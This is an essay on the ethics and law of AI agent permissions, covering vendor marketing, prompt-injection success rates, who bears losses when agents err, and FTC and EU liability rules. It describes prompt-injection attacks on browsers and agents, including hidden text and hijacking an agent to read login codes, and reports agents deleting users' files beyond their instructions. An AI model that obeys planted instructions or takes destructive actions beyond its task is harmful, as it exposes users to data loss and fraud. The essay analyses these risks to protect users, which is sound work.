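Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its Comet browser in July 2025. Thurrott's *Perplexity Launches an AI Web Browser* quotes the announcement's vague claim that the company built Comet to let the internet "amplify our intelligence". Quartz's *Nvidia-backed Perplexity takes on Google with a new AI-powered browser* describes an agent that can "think, act, and decide for you". A user might infer from this that it's safe to leave decisions to Comet, but the words are Quartz's summary of Perplexity's pitch, so they aren't direct evidence of how the company worded its marketing.

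The access that Comet requested is better documented. *For privacy and security, think twice before granting AI access* (Whittaker, 2025) reports that when the news site TechCrunch tried to connect a Google Calendar, Comet asked for permission to manage drafts and send emails, download contacts, edit events on every calendar, and copy the user's entire company directory. Someone who wants a summary of their meetings probably wouldn't expect to grant this much access. But Perplexity disclosed the access in the request itself. The request violates the principle of least privilege, which is a different fault from understating risk.

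Perplexity's statement that much of the data stays on the user's device seems like a half-truth. Whittaker points out that users still grant the company rights to use their information, including to improve its AI models. Someone who heard only about local storage could easily conclude that Perplexity had no such rights.

Security researchers soon found ways to mislead Comet. CyberInsider describes experiments in which Guardio Labs got it to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart site and click through a phishing email that appeared to come from the bank Wells Fargo. The browser company Brave found that invisible text in a page or screenshot could inject commands. These results show that Comet was risky, but not what Perplexity knew in July. Without the company's own tests or documents from that month, we can't tell whether it knowingly understated the risk of prompt injection. The claims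 it made after the results came out are easier to judge, because by then it had been told about the risk.

Perplexity responded by adding a visible record of the agent's clicks and a prompt asking whether the user wants to browse manually or let Comet do it, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. SiliconANGLE reports that Perplexity's later desktop agent keeps a log and asks for approval before it sends email or deletes files.

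The Comet case shows a weakness in the test, which favors companies that investigate less. A vendor has plenty of evidence to disclose if it runs thousands of attacks on its agent before launch, but nothing to understate if it runs none. Judging a vendor that ran none requires knowing what a careful vendor would have tested, which marketing material doesn't show.

### Gemini, chores and login codes

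Google added computer use to its Gemini app for the Mac on 19 November 2026. The agent can work in apps, local files and websites, using a background window while the user does something else (Clarke, 2026, *Google Brings Gemini Computer Use to Mac, Expanding Its AI Agent Capabilities*). Google titled its announcement *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026). "Chores" suggests tasks like renaming files or copying figures into a spreadsheet, where a mistake would be little more than annoying.

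Google's documentation describes more serious possibilities, according to *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026). Gemini can read the login codes that banks and other services send as a second check on identity. These codes protect people because a thief with a stolen password usually can't see them. If hidden instructions took control of an agent with access to both the browser and the messaging app, the agent might get past both checks by requesting a password reset and reading the code. Google also warns that instructions planted in one app could trigger actions in another, and that code editors and developer tools are especially risky.

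Even a careful user could be surprised that "Always allow" applies to later tasks as well as the current one, and that Gemini's file backups expire within 24 hours or when the user enters a new prompt. Someone who starts a second task before checking the first may lose the chance to undo the first one's changes.

Google hasn't concealed these risks. Its *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* had already told developers that the safeguards address "some of the prompt injection risks". Google also lets users choose which apps Gemini can enter, watch a live preview and confirm sensitive operations. The headline about chores is harmless if people see the warning about login codes while they are choosing apps. But if they have to find the warning on a help page, Google has left out a fact that could well change their decision. The headline and the documentation don't show which is the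 case.

### What a 1% attack rate means

A vendor could try to avoid the problem by publishing a number, but people can easily misread one. Suppose that 1% of attempts at prompt injection succeed against an agent. If the attempts are independent, and *p* is the success rate, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 39% after 50 attempts and 63% after 100. A user who reads that the agent blocks 99% of attacks may not realize that someone who keeps trying will probably get through.

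Real figures vary a good deal. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a public contest in 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. The models are older ones, and the last three columns apply the formula to their results:

| Model | Success per attempt | At least one success in 10 | In 50 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
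| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 12% | 48% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An attack counted as a success only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. If an agent forwarded a tax return and then mentioned it, the attack did not count, so the share of attacks that did some harm may have been higher than the success rate.

No attempt succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode in the Trajectory Labs test, but that result is consistent with a true success rate of just under 0.4%. At that rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about a third of the time.

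These percentages are not a user's risk over a year, mainly because most pages and emails contain no attack. If *q* is the share that do, and an agent reads *n* of them in a year, the yearly risk is:

1 − (1 − *p* × *q*)ⁿ

Suppose a hypothetical user's agent reads 10,000 pages and emails a year, with *p* still at 1%. The yearly risk is 63% if one in 100 contains an attack, about 10% if one in 1,000 does, and about 1% if one in 10,000 does. The vendor could publish the same success rate in all three cases. The risk also depends on who the user is, since a company's finance director probably attracts more attacks than a student.

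The attempts also aren't independent. An average of 1% could mean that every attack has a 1% chance on each attempt, or that one attack in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. In the second case, a user who receives the same randomly chosen attack 100 times has a 1% risk, not 63%, because repeating a failed attack doesn't help. But attackers don't choose at random, and once they find an attack that works, they can use it on everyone until the vendor fixes the flaw. OpenClaw's maintainers cite published success rates above 80% against leading defences when attackers can adapt. At 80%, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 96% of the time.

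A claim like "blocks 99% of attacks" could make one reader too relaxed and frighten another needlessly. The number is more useful if the vendor also explains how many times attackers could try, whether they could learn from their failures, and what counted as a success.

### What vendors can reply

Vendors can fairly object that a slogan has no room for every caveat. But the test covers everything a user sees before granting access, including setup screens, which have room for a sentence. OpenAI fitted its main warning about Atlas into a single sentence. OpenClaw's home page would need only a few extra words to tell people which setting they start with.

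The calculation above supports another objection, that risk figures mislead lay readers. A vendor that printed "1%" beside the Allow button might leave users worse informed than before. However, the vendor can describe what could happen without using a number. For example, it could tell the story of the agent that resigned on its user's behalf, which shows why a request to draft one email can end with a different one being sent.

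The most serious reply is that people can be worse off for refusing a useful tool. If a frightening warning persuades someone who struggles with a keyboard to give up an agent that could handle their correspondence, they may lose far more than the risk justified. Overstating a risk is also an error, and a vendor has good reason to avoid it. But this is an argument for accurate warnings, not for understated ones. It is also weaker when a narrower permission would be enough, because a user who is told to "connect only the folder you need" loses much less than one who is led to close the app.

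### Whether the marketing changes what people grant

The published accounts of these launches describe what companies claimed and what researchers found. They don't include figures on how much access users granted because of the claims, so any estimate of that effect has to rely on indirect evidence.

The most suggestive evidence comes from the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which people who wrongly thought a task needed some data were about twice as likely to share it as people who knew it didn't. Marketing that presents an agent as most useful when it can reach everything may therefore work by changing what people think the agent needs, even if their view of the danger stays the same. Telling people that one folder is enough might correct that belief, but a warning about prompt injection wouldn't. The difference between the two groups probably overstates what marketing could do, because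 the experiment didn't assign those beliefs at random, and people who are happy to share may also be quicker to assume that sharing is necessary.

Marketing can also widen access without changing anyone's opinion about permissions, by persuading people to install an agent whose default settings grant broad access. This seems the most likely route for OpenClaw, which runs outside the sandbox by default. A study that asked users how they chose their permissions would miss this effect, because many of them just kept the defaults.

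Separating the company's influence from everyone else's would be even harder. Willison turned off Claude Code's permission checks after another programmer recommended it, and a novice may learn about an agent from a video the vendor had nothing to do with. People who respond to a slogan about an AI that does things may already have wanted to give an agent broad access.

Companies whose users sign in to an account, such as OpenAI and Google, could show different launch pages to different users and compare the settings each group chose. The OpenClaw Foundation would find this difficult because, by default, an installation sends it only a daily check for new versions. The foundation can't tell from its own records how many people have ever turned the sandbox on.

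## Who is responsible when a broad grant goes wrong

Someone has to bear the loss when an agent misuses its permissions, even if nobody can measure how far marketing led the user to widen them. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Claude wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness," according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions out of Claude's reach.

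The apology reads like an admission of responsibility, but Claude has no money to pay for a year's work and nothing to lose by admitting fault. If Dropbox had kept no copies, Baude would have borne the loss unless Anthropic or someone else covered it. Whether that would have been fair is a moral question, and a court might assign the loss differently.

### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing repair

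People can cause harm without being to blame for it. Goetze (2022) explains in *Mind the Gap* that blame also requires that the person had some control over what happened and knew or should have known what could follow. Owing repair is distinct from both causing harm and being to blame, and means having a duty to help put things right, for example by recovering lost files or paying for them.

Goetze borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful, sober truck driver runs over a child who dashes into the road. The driver caused the death but isn't to blame for it, and should still be willing to try to make things right. Similarly, if a small child pours hot gravy over a cousin, we expect the parents to apologize and help clean up, even though they didn't pour it.

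When an agent deletes files, it is often hard to say who is to blame, because the user didn't choose the deletion and the developers couldn't have predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Matthias's argument that this creates a "responsibility gap", because the less people can control a technology, the less reason there is to hold them responsible for it. Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame, but thinks developers must still respond, because their decisions, such as what data to train a system on and when its training is finished, shape how it behaves. That response could be an explanation or a fix, so this view doesn't settle who should pay for the lost files.

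### The argument that the user bears the loss

1. The agent asked the user for access.
2. The vendor told the user about the risk.
3. The user could have refused.
4. Whoever freely accepts a known risk bears its results.

The first premise is flawed because agreeing to give an agent access to files isn't agreeing to lose them. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its user had told it to change only a test copy. Cross attributes this to a Windows junction, a link from one folder to another, which led Claude to misjudge where the copy ended. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Reddit commenters blamed the user.

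The commenters could reply that anyone who delegates a job is responsible for its foreseeable mishaps. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues this about hacking tools. But people differ in what they can foresee. An experienced programmer should know that an agent can break a written instruction, while most other people would expect the agent to follow it.

Hardly anyone would learn from a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" that they could lose a year's work. Even so, people are sometimes bound by notices they never took in. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, imagines a gym that is closing and tells members to empty their lockers by 1 April. A member who forgets can't complain when the gym gives his shoes to charity. He never decided to give them up, but he had the choice. Scanlon thinks having a choice under good enough conditions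 matters more than consciously making one.

Scanlon adds that the force of an unread waiver may depend on how much is at stake and how hard it would be for others to do more. The gym can't store old shoes forever, but a vendor can easily add a sentence to a permission screen. An unread notice might therefore be enough to make a user bear the loss of some duplicate photos, but not of their only copy of a book.

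The freedom to refuse also counts for less when someone doesn't understand the choice. Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, discusses a 14-year-old who signs a long-term contract without an adult's guidance. The teenager could have refused, but it seems wrong to enforce the contract. One reason to still hold adults to their choices is that they have more knowledge, experience and self-control. That reason works for most purchases, but an adult who has never heard of Full Disk Access lacks the relevant knowledge.

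Scanlon calls the last premise the forfeiture view, and Voorhoeve tests it with the example of a town that has to remove hazardous material. Officials could warn everyone thoroughly, but they know that one curious resident would go to look anyway and suffer permanent lung damage. They could instead make the work safer, but that would leave too little money to warn everyone, and one resident who missed the warning would go for a walk and cough for a week. On the forfeiture view, the officials should choose the warnings, because the curious resident would have only herself to blame. Voorhoeve thinks they should make the work safer, because people have a claim to protection from their own unwise choices.

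For an agent, the equivalent of safer work would be keeping deleted files for a month. A user who ignored every warning might then spend an afternoon recovering an archive instead of losing it. A defender of the forfeiture view could answer that people who never suffer for carelessness have little reason to take care, though a lost afternoon is some reason. A more serious limit is that Voorhoeve's officials choose a policy before anyone gets hurt. The case is a good argument that vendors should make deletions reversible, but it doesn't show that they must compensate every careless user afterwards.

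### The argument that the vendor bears the loss

The argument against the vendor is that it knew more than the user about how the agent fails, chose the default settings, could reduce the risk most easily and profited from the product. Knowledge and control are ordinary grounds for blame, but profit and ability can be reasons to repair harm even without blame. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, summarizes David Miller's theory that causing a problem, benefiting from it and being able to solve it can each give someone a duty to fix it. Miller was writing about global poverty, but his three reasons also apply to software companies.

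A vendor can fairly object that users differ and that it can't foresee what is on their disks. It has the test results, but only the user knows which folder holds the sole copy of a thesis. This is also a reason to start with narrow access, since users can ask for more later but can't recover the only copy of a file once it is lost.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes placing responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent. For home users, this could mean that the vendor is responsible for the default settings and users are responsible for any they change. That seems mostly fair, but a vendor could escape responsibility by writing a setup guide that tells users to change the defaults.

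The point about cheap prevention comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* notes that his phrase "cheapest cost avoider" has become part of the common language of accident law. In a made-up example, a vendor with a million users could make deletions reversible for $2 million. If each user instead spent an hour setting up backups, and an hour was worth $20, the total would be $20 million. The vendor can prevent accidental deletion far more cheaply, but the user may be the cheaper one to prevent leaks, since taking a passport scan out of a folder takes a minute.

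Goetze objects that being well placed to prevent harm doesn't by itself explain why someone should answer for it. A skilled stranger might also be able to fix an agent easily, but the vendor built the agent and so has a connection to the harm that the stranger lacks.

Profit is a weaker reason, because the user also benefits from the agent. But a vendor's income lets it spread losses across all its users. If one user in 1,000 lost $500 worth of work each year, covering those losses would cost 50 cents per user annually. Careful users would then be paying for careless ones, which they may reasonably resent.

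Vendors can also say that customers asked for broad access. Some did, and complained about every permission prompt. But a person who mistakenly believes an agent needs the whole disk to sort their photos has asked only for sorted photos, not for the risk that comes with broad access.

Protecting users can also become paternalism. Scanlon observes that people value making certain choices themselves because being refused suggests they aren't competent, as when a mother insists on choosing her teenager's clothes. Steve Yegge could reasonably feel insulted if a vendor removed the setting that turns off permission checks. Narrow defaults leave him free to change them. A duty to compensate users doesn't directly limit his choices either, but a vendor that had to pay for every loss would probably remove its riskiest settings. It is therefore better to hold vendors responsible for losses from their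 defaults and undisclosed risks than for losses from settings that informed users sought out.

### Why blame falls on the nearest human

After an accident, people often blame someone before weighing such arguments. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person similarly absorbs the blame, and people go on seeing the technology as sound.

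During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish points out that the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator. The operators had to judge it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they misjudged the level.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the automation handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already recognized the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure. A permission screen can shift blame to the user in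 the same way if people assume it worked whenever it appeared and the user clicked.

Publicity can make this worse. Elish quotes a 1986 newspaper article in which an expert said the Airbus A320 would be "smart enough" to protect people from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Yet US regulations kept the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft. Agent vendors create a similar conflict when they promote a product as able to work unattended but tell users on a help page to watch it.

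But unlike pilots, who don't design their own cockpits, users choose some of their agents' permissions. Summer Yue decided to connect her mailbox to OpenClaw, but once the agent began deleting emails, she couldn't stop it from her phone. She is more responsible for connecting the mailbox than for failing to stop the agent, though the phrase "rookie mistake" makes the whole episode sound like her fault. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not pursue their legal rights.

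Experiments only partly support Elish's account. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In a later experiment, in which the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) suggests that blame might shift this way because people see an AI system as confined to its role and so hold the human more responsible.

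Another version added a developer who had failed to run security tests. Participants then blamed the user less, even though the user had still left the system unsupervised. The blame they put on the AI hardly changed.

These findings may differ from Elish's cases because the participants knew what every party had done, whereas people reading the first news of an accident rarely do. Elish herself notes an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the public heard about it, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians.

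People's intuitions are still an unreliable guide to who deserves blame. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the blame assigned to the user fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing.

### One agent with two advertisements

Suppose two companies sell identical agents with identical permission screens. One advertises its agent as "safe for everything". The other says in its advertisement that the agent sometimes deletes files outside its working folder. A customer of each company gives the agent access to the whole disk, and both customers lose their family photos.

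If neither customer saw an advertisement, the wording doesn't affect what they are owed. The company with the false slogan still did wrong by trying to mislead people, but the slogan didn't harm this customer.

If the customer granted access because they believed the slogan, the company helped cause both the grant and the deletion. It is to blame for both and owes the customer a remedy. It can't claim that the customer knowingly accepted a risk that it told them didn't exist. Even *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which holds users responsible for safe use once they agree to the terms, allows an exception when a tool doesn't make its best effort to keep its "advertised promises".

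A customer who didn't believe the slogan and would have granted access anyway has a weaker claim. They can still complain that the company sold a faulty agent, but the other company's customer can make the same complaint.

A customer who read the candid advertisement bears some of the loss, because they had a fair chance to choose a single folder. They bear much less if the only alternative to granting access to the whole disk was not using the agent. The company must still fix the fault, because otherwise vendors could save money by publishing lists of failures instead of repairing them. Scanlon treats a warning as one form of protection and asks whether people could reasonably have expected more. The warning probably wasn't enough if the company could have made the deletions reversible for $2 a customer.

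In practice, nobody can tell which customers a slogan persuaded. Suppose that 60 of every 100 customers grant full access after seeing "safe for everything", compared with 35 of 100 similar customers who see the candid advertisement. The slogan accounts for about 25 of the 60 grants, or 42%. The company could pay 42% of each loss for the slogan, in addition to anything it owes for the fault itself. This would give too much to customers the slogan didn't persuade and too little to those it misled, but it seems fairer than ignoring the slogan just because no individual can prove its effect. It also fits the widespread view, described in *Distributing Responsibility* (Tadros, 2020), that fair compensation varies with a person's responsibility for the harm.

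### Four harder cases

An expert who switches off all permission prompts should bear most of their own losses, because they knew the risk and looked for the setting. Claude Code even puts "dangerously" in the setting's name. But the expert accepted only the risks they could have known about. If an undisclosed fault lets the agent escape a sandbox the expert left on, the vendor is still to blame.

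The expert also can't accept risks for other people. Elish describes how a self-driving Uber car, a modified Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. An expert whose unsupervised agent leaks a client's records is in a position like Uber's, and is responsible for making amends to the client even if they willingly accepted the risk for themselves.

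A novice who followed the vendor's setup guide did what a better-informed company told them to. If the guide said to turn on Full Disk Access and didn't mention the danger, the vendor is to blame for the grant and owes most of the repair. The novice may have been careless not to keep a backup, but the guide could have told them to make one. If the instructions came from a stranger's video, the presenter deserves some of the blame and the vendor less. By Goetze's reasoning, the vendor should still help recover the files and fix the fault, because it designed the agent that deleted them.

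An unpaid open-source developer made no profit and may have no money to compensate anyone, so the main remaining reason for them to repair the harm is that they helped cause it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility lies with the agent's owner, the person who triggered the action, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted shell access, or the company that trained the model. Being unpaid should reduce what developers owe in money, but they should still be honest about known flaws. OpenClaw's maintainers, for example, could correct a sentence on their home page at almost no cost. Cloud companies might fairly bear some of the cost of repair, since they earn money when people run the free program on their servers.

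Apple has a small share of the responsibility for grants made on the old screen, even when another company's agent did the damage, because it designed the permission. macOS often gave developers no narrower option that worked, and the name "Full Disk Access" didn't tell users that the permission covered their messages. Being able to block a grant isn't enough to make an operating system maker responsible, since by that standard Apple would have to answer for nearly every loss on a Mac.

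Once macOS 27.3 reaches the public, anyone who clicks through its red warnings will have little reason to complain to Apple, just as Volvo wasn't at fault for safety features that Uber disabled. Users who granted access earlier have a better complaint. Apple has said publicly that the risk will grow, and macOS already keeps a list of the apps with this access. Apple owes these users at least a single notification, which would give them the choice that the new screen gives everyone else.

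## What the law requires of vendors

Users may be able to sue a vendor over misleading marketing, a defective product or the misuse of personal data, but not for neglecting a moral duty. Regulators can enforce some of the same rules without waiting for anyone to sue. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before AI agents existed.

Suppose someone sees an advertisement that calls an agent safe, gives the agent full access to their home computer, and asks it to tidy up their files. It deletes the family photos and emails a friend's private letter to a stranger. What the user can legally recover depends heavily on where they live, and deleting the photos gives rise to different claims than disclosing the letter.

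### How the FTC judges a claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set three conditions:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was actually misled.
- It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. If a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers an ordinary member of that group.
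- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect a person's choice of a product or conduct towards it.

This resembles the five-step test for understated risk, except that a late warning, such as one on the setup screen, helps the vendor less. The FTC looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", and accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A company that attracts customers with a deceptive claim may break the law even if it tells them the truth later.

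The FTC doesn't hold companies responsible for every misreading of their claims. In its example, the name "Danish pastry" isn't deceptive just because a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously, so OpenClaw's "the AI that really does things" is probably allowed. But it rejected this defence from a company that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because other inflated claims in the advertisement made the phrase more believable.

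People deciding what an agent may open would probably take "safe" to mean that the agent won't damage or leak their files, though a vendor might call the word an opinion. The FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material, so it wouldn't need a survey to show that "safe" matters to buyers.

Vendors also need evidence for their claims before they advertise. The FTC (1984) requires a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim, including one that an advertisement only implies. The amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the cost of testing, the harm a false claim could do, and what experts consider reasonable. A company that says "tests prove" a claim must have tests that prove it. Evidence that the company gathers later may persuade the FTC not to bring a case, but it doesn't excuse the company for having none when the advertisement ran.

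This partly fixes the five-step test's weakness with vendors that never look for flaws, because a vendor that hasn't tested its agent against attacks has no basis for advertising that the agent resists them.

### Zoom's encryption and GoDaddy's security

The FTC alleged that Zoom had misled users since at least June 2016 by promising "end-to-end" encryption, which means that only the people in a meeting can read its contents (*Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment*, 2020). Zoom held keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings, and it used weaker encryption than it advertised. It also told users that it encrypted recordings as soon as a meeting ended, but it stored some unencrypted for up to 60 days.

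The FTC's case against Zoom also covered a July 2018 update that secretly installed a program on Macs. The program bypassed a Safari warning that would have asked users whether they wanted to open Zoom. It stayed on the computer after people deleted Zoom, and in some circumstances it reinstalled the app. The FTC alleged that installing the program without adequate notice or consent was unfair, and that Zoom's release notes were deceptive because they didn't adequately disclose what the update did. A vendor whose agent bypassed a macOS permission prompt without telling users would invite much the same complaint.

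Unfairness is a separate test from deception and doesn't require a misleading claim. According to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The FTC could therefore challenge a dangerous default that no advertisement mentions. The vendor would probably reply that users could have avoided the injury by changing the setting, so the evidence on how few people understand permissions would matter a great deal.

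Zoom settled with the FTC, whose commissioners approved the final order by three votes to two in January 2021. The order requires Zoom to run a security programme, check every update for security flaws, and undergo an independent assessment every two years. It also bans Zoom from misrepresenting its privacy and security, including how much control users have over them. Zoom could face a civil penalty of up to $43,280 for each later violation, but the settlement offered injured consumers no remedy, as IAPP's *FTC-Zoom agreement highlights security* points out.

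The web hosting company GoDaddy advertised "award-winning security". According to Parker Poe's *Federal Trade Commission Finalizes Order with Web Hosting* (2025), the FTC alleged that GoDaddy lacked basic protections such as a second login check for administrators. Attackers got into customers' websites and data several times between 2019 and 2022. In May 2025, the FTC finalised an order requiring GoDaddy to set up a security programme, accept independent reviews and stop misrepresenting its security.

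Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the claims. The facts were also easier to establish than they would be for an agent. Zoom's claim depended on whether it held the encryption keys, whereas every agent fails sometimes, and nobody has decided how rarely one must fail before a vendor may call it safe. No FTC order seems to deal with permissions that a home user gave an AI agent.

Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, so they have to rely on state consumer protection laws, many of which allow private claims, or on their state's attorney general. The FTC's authority generally doesn't extend to genuine nonprofits, so it may not cover the foundation that runs OpenClaw.

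According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints are about conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions or gave dangerous medical advice, not about access to users' computers. Rulings in these cases could still show what courts think a company promises when it calls an AI product safe.

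### Misleading actions and omissions in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers half-truths and buried warnings. Under Article 6, a factually correct claim is still misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about, for example, a product's risks. Under Article 7, a company can mislead by leaving out information that the average consumer needs, or by giving it unclearly or too late. A court must consider both any limits on space and whether the company provided the information by other means. If a slogan is too short to include a warning, the vendor can't easily use that to excuse leaving the warning off the setup screen too.

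The claim or omission must also be likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have made. Paying for an agent is clearly such a decision, but it is less clear whether giving more access to an agent the user already has is one. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that even deciding to enter a shop can count, so a court might well include a permission that determines how someone uses a paid service. Granting access meets the FTC's condition more easily, because it is conduct towards a product.

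National authorities can demand evidence for factual claims. Since 2022, EU countries have also had to let consumers seek remedies themselves, including compensation. Britain has similar rules, and since April 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide cases itself and fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

### Defective products in the United States

Product liability doesn't depend on advertising. It is mostly state law, and many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under its test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. For an agent that deletes photos, the alternative might be moving files to the trash or limiting the agent to one folder. A working example, such as the holding area in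 YoloFS, would help the claimant, though the vendor could point out that YoloFS runs only on Linux.

A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. The claimant generally has to show that a better warning would have prevented the harm. The experiments on AI disclaimers could help the vendor here, because if general warnings hardly change what people do, the lack of a line such as "AI can make mistakes" probably didn't cause the loss. The claim is stronger if the vendor failed to tell users to keep the only copies of their photos where the agent can't reach them.

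American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to continue where they concerned defects in its app rather than the ideas it expressed. That reasoning seems to suit agents, since deleting a file is not expressing an idea. But the case concerned a teenager's death, whereas product liability usually excludes purely financial losses, and it isn't settled whether deleted photos count as damaged property.

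### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for destroyed data. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took all reasonable care. The recitals, which explain the binding articles, confirm that the rules cover AI systems and software that runs in the cloud (European Union, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024).

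The directive applies to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved by one day. Earlier products, such as Claude Cowork, which came out in January 2026, stay under the 1985 directive. This cutoff is hard to apply to software that changes every week, because an update counts as a new product only if it substantially modifies the old one, for instance by adding an unforeseen function that increases the risk. Giving an agent control of other apps might qualify, while fixing a button would not. Courts will have to decide which updates do.

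The directive also covers only some of the losses that an agent can cause:

| Loss to a home user | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Family photos with no other copy | Yes, as data not used for professional purposes |
| The same photos, with a free backup | Usually not, because there is no financial loss |
| A professor's only copy of lecture notes | No, because the data are professional |
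| A file used for both work and private life | No |
| A private letter that the agent sent to a stranger | No, because a leak isn't destruction of data |
| Money sent to the wrong account | Not by itself, because the loss is purely financial |

William Baude could not have used the directive for his syllabus and lecture notes even if Dropbox had kept no copies.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. A court must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so the word "safe" in an advertisement can raise the standard the agent has to meet. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and the European Union adds that a manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

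Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes people make with machinery when they lose concentration. Approval fatigue is a similar lapse, and vendors know about it because Anthropic has published figures on it. A product that relies on users to read the fiftieth permission request as carefully as the first may therefore be defectively designed, though no court has decided this.

The vendor's best argument is that no agent is immune to prompt injection, so the public can't be entitled to expect immunity. A court could accept this and still find an agent defective because it had access to far more than its task needed, or because its vendor had called it safe. The argument is weaker when an agent accidentally deletes files, since ordinary computers have let people recover deleted files from a trash folder for decades.

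A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so it gains nothing by leaving its agent untested. Prompt injection has been public knowledge for years, which would make this defence hard to use. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker who planted the instructions.

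The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle exploding, which is the example in the recitals. If a case is too technical to prove in the normal way, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The vendor can contest each of these presumptions.

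A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the user's negligence contributed to the loss. The directive's recitals give the example of failing to install an update. The directive leaves open whether granting an agent full access or keeping no backup is negligent, and the answer could depend on the instructions in the setup guide.

### Free software and liability caps

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which in principle includes software from nonprofits. It does apply if the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data and uses them for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. OpenClaw is free and by default sends its foundation almost no data, so it is probably exempt. A company that builds OpenClaw into a product it sells can be liable for OpenClaw's defects. The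 cloud companies that offered OpenClaw to the public could therefore be liable if they supplied a product rather than just rented out a server.

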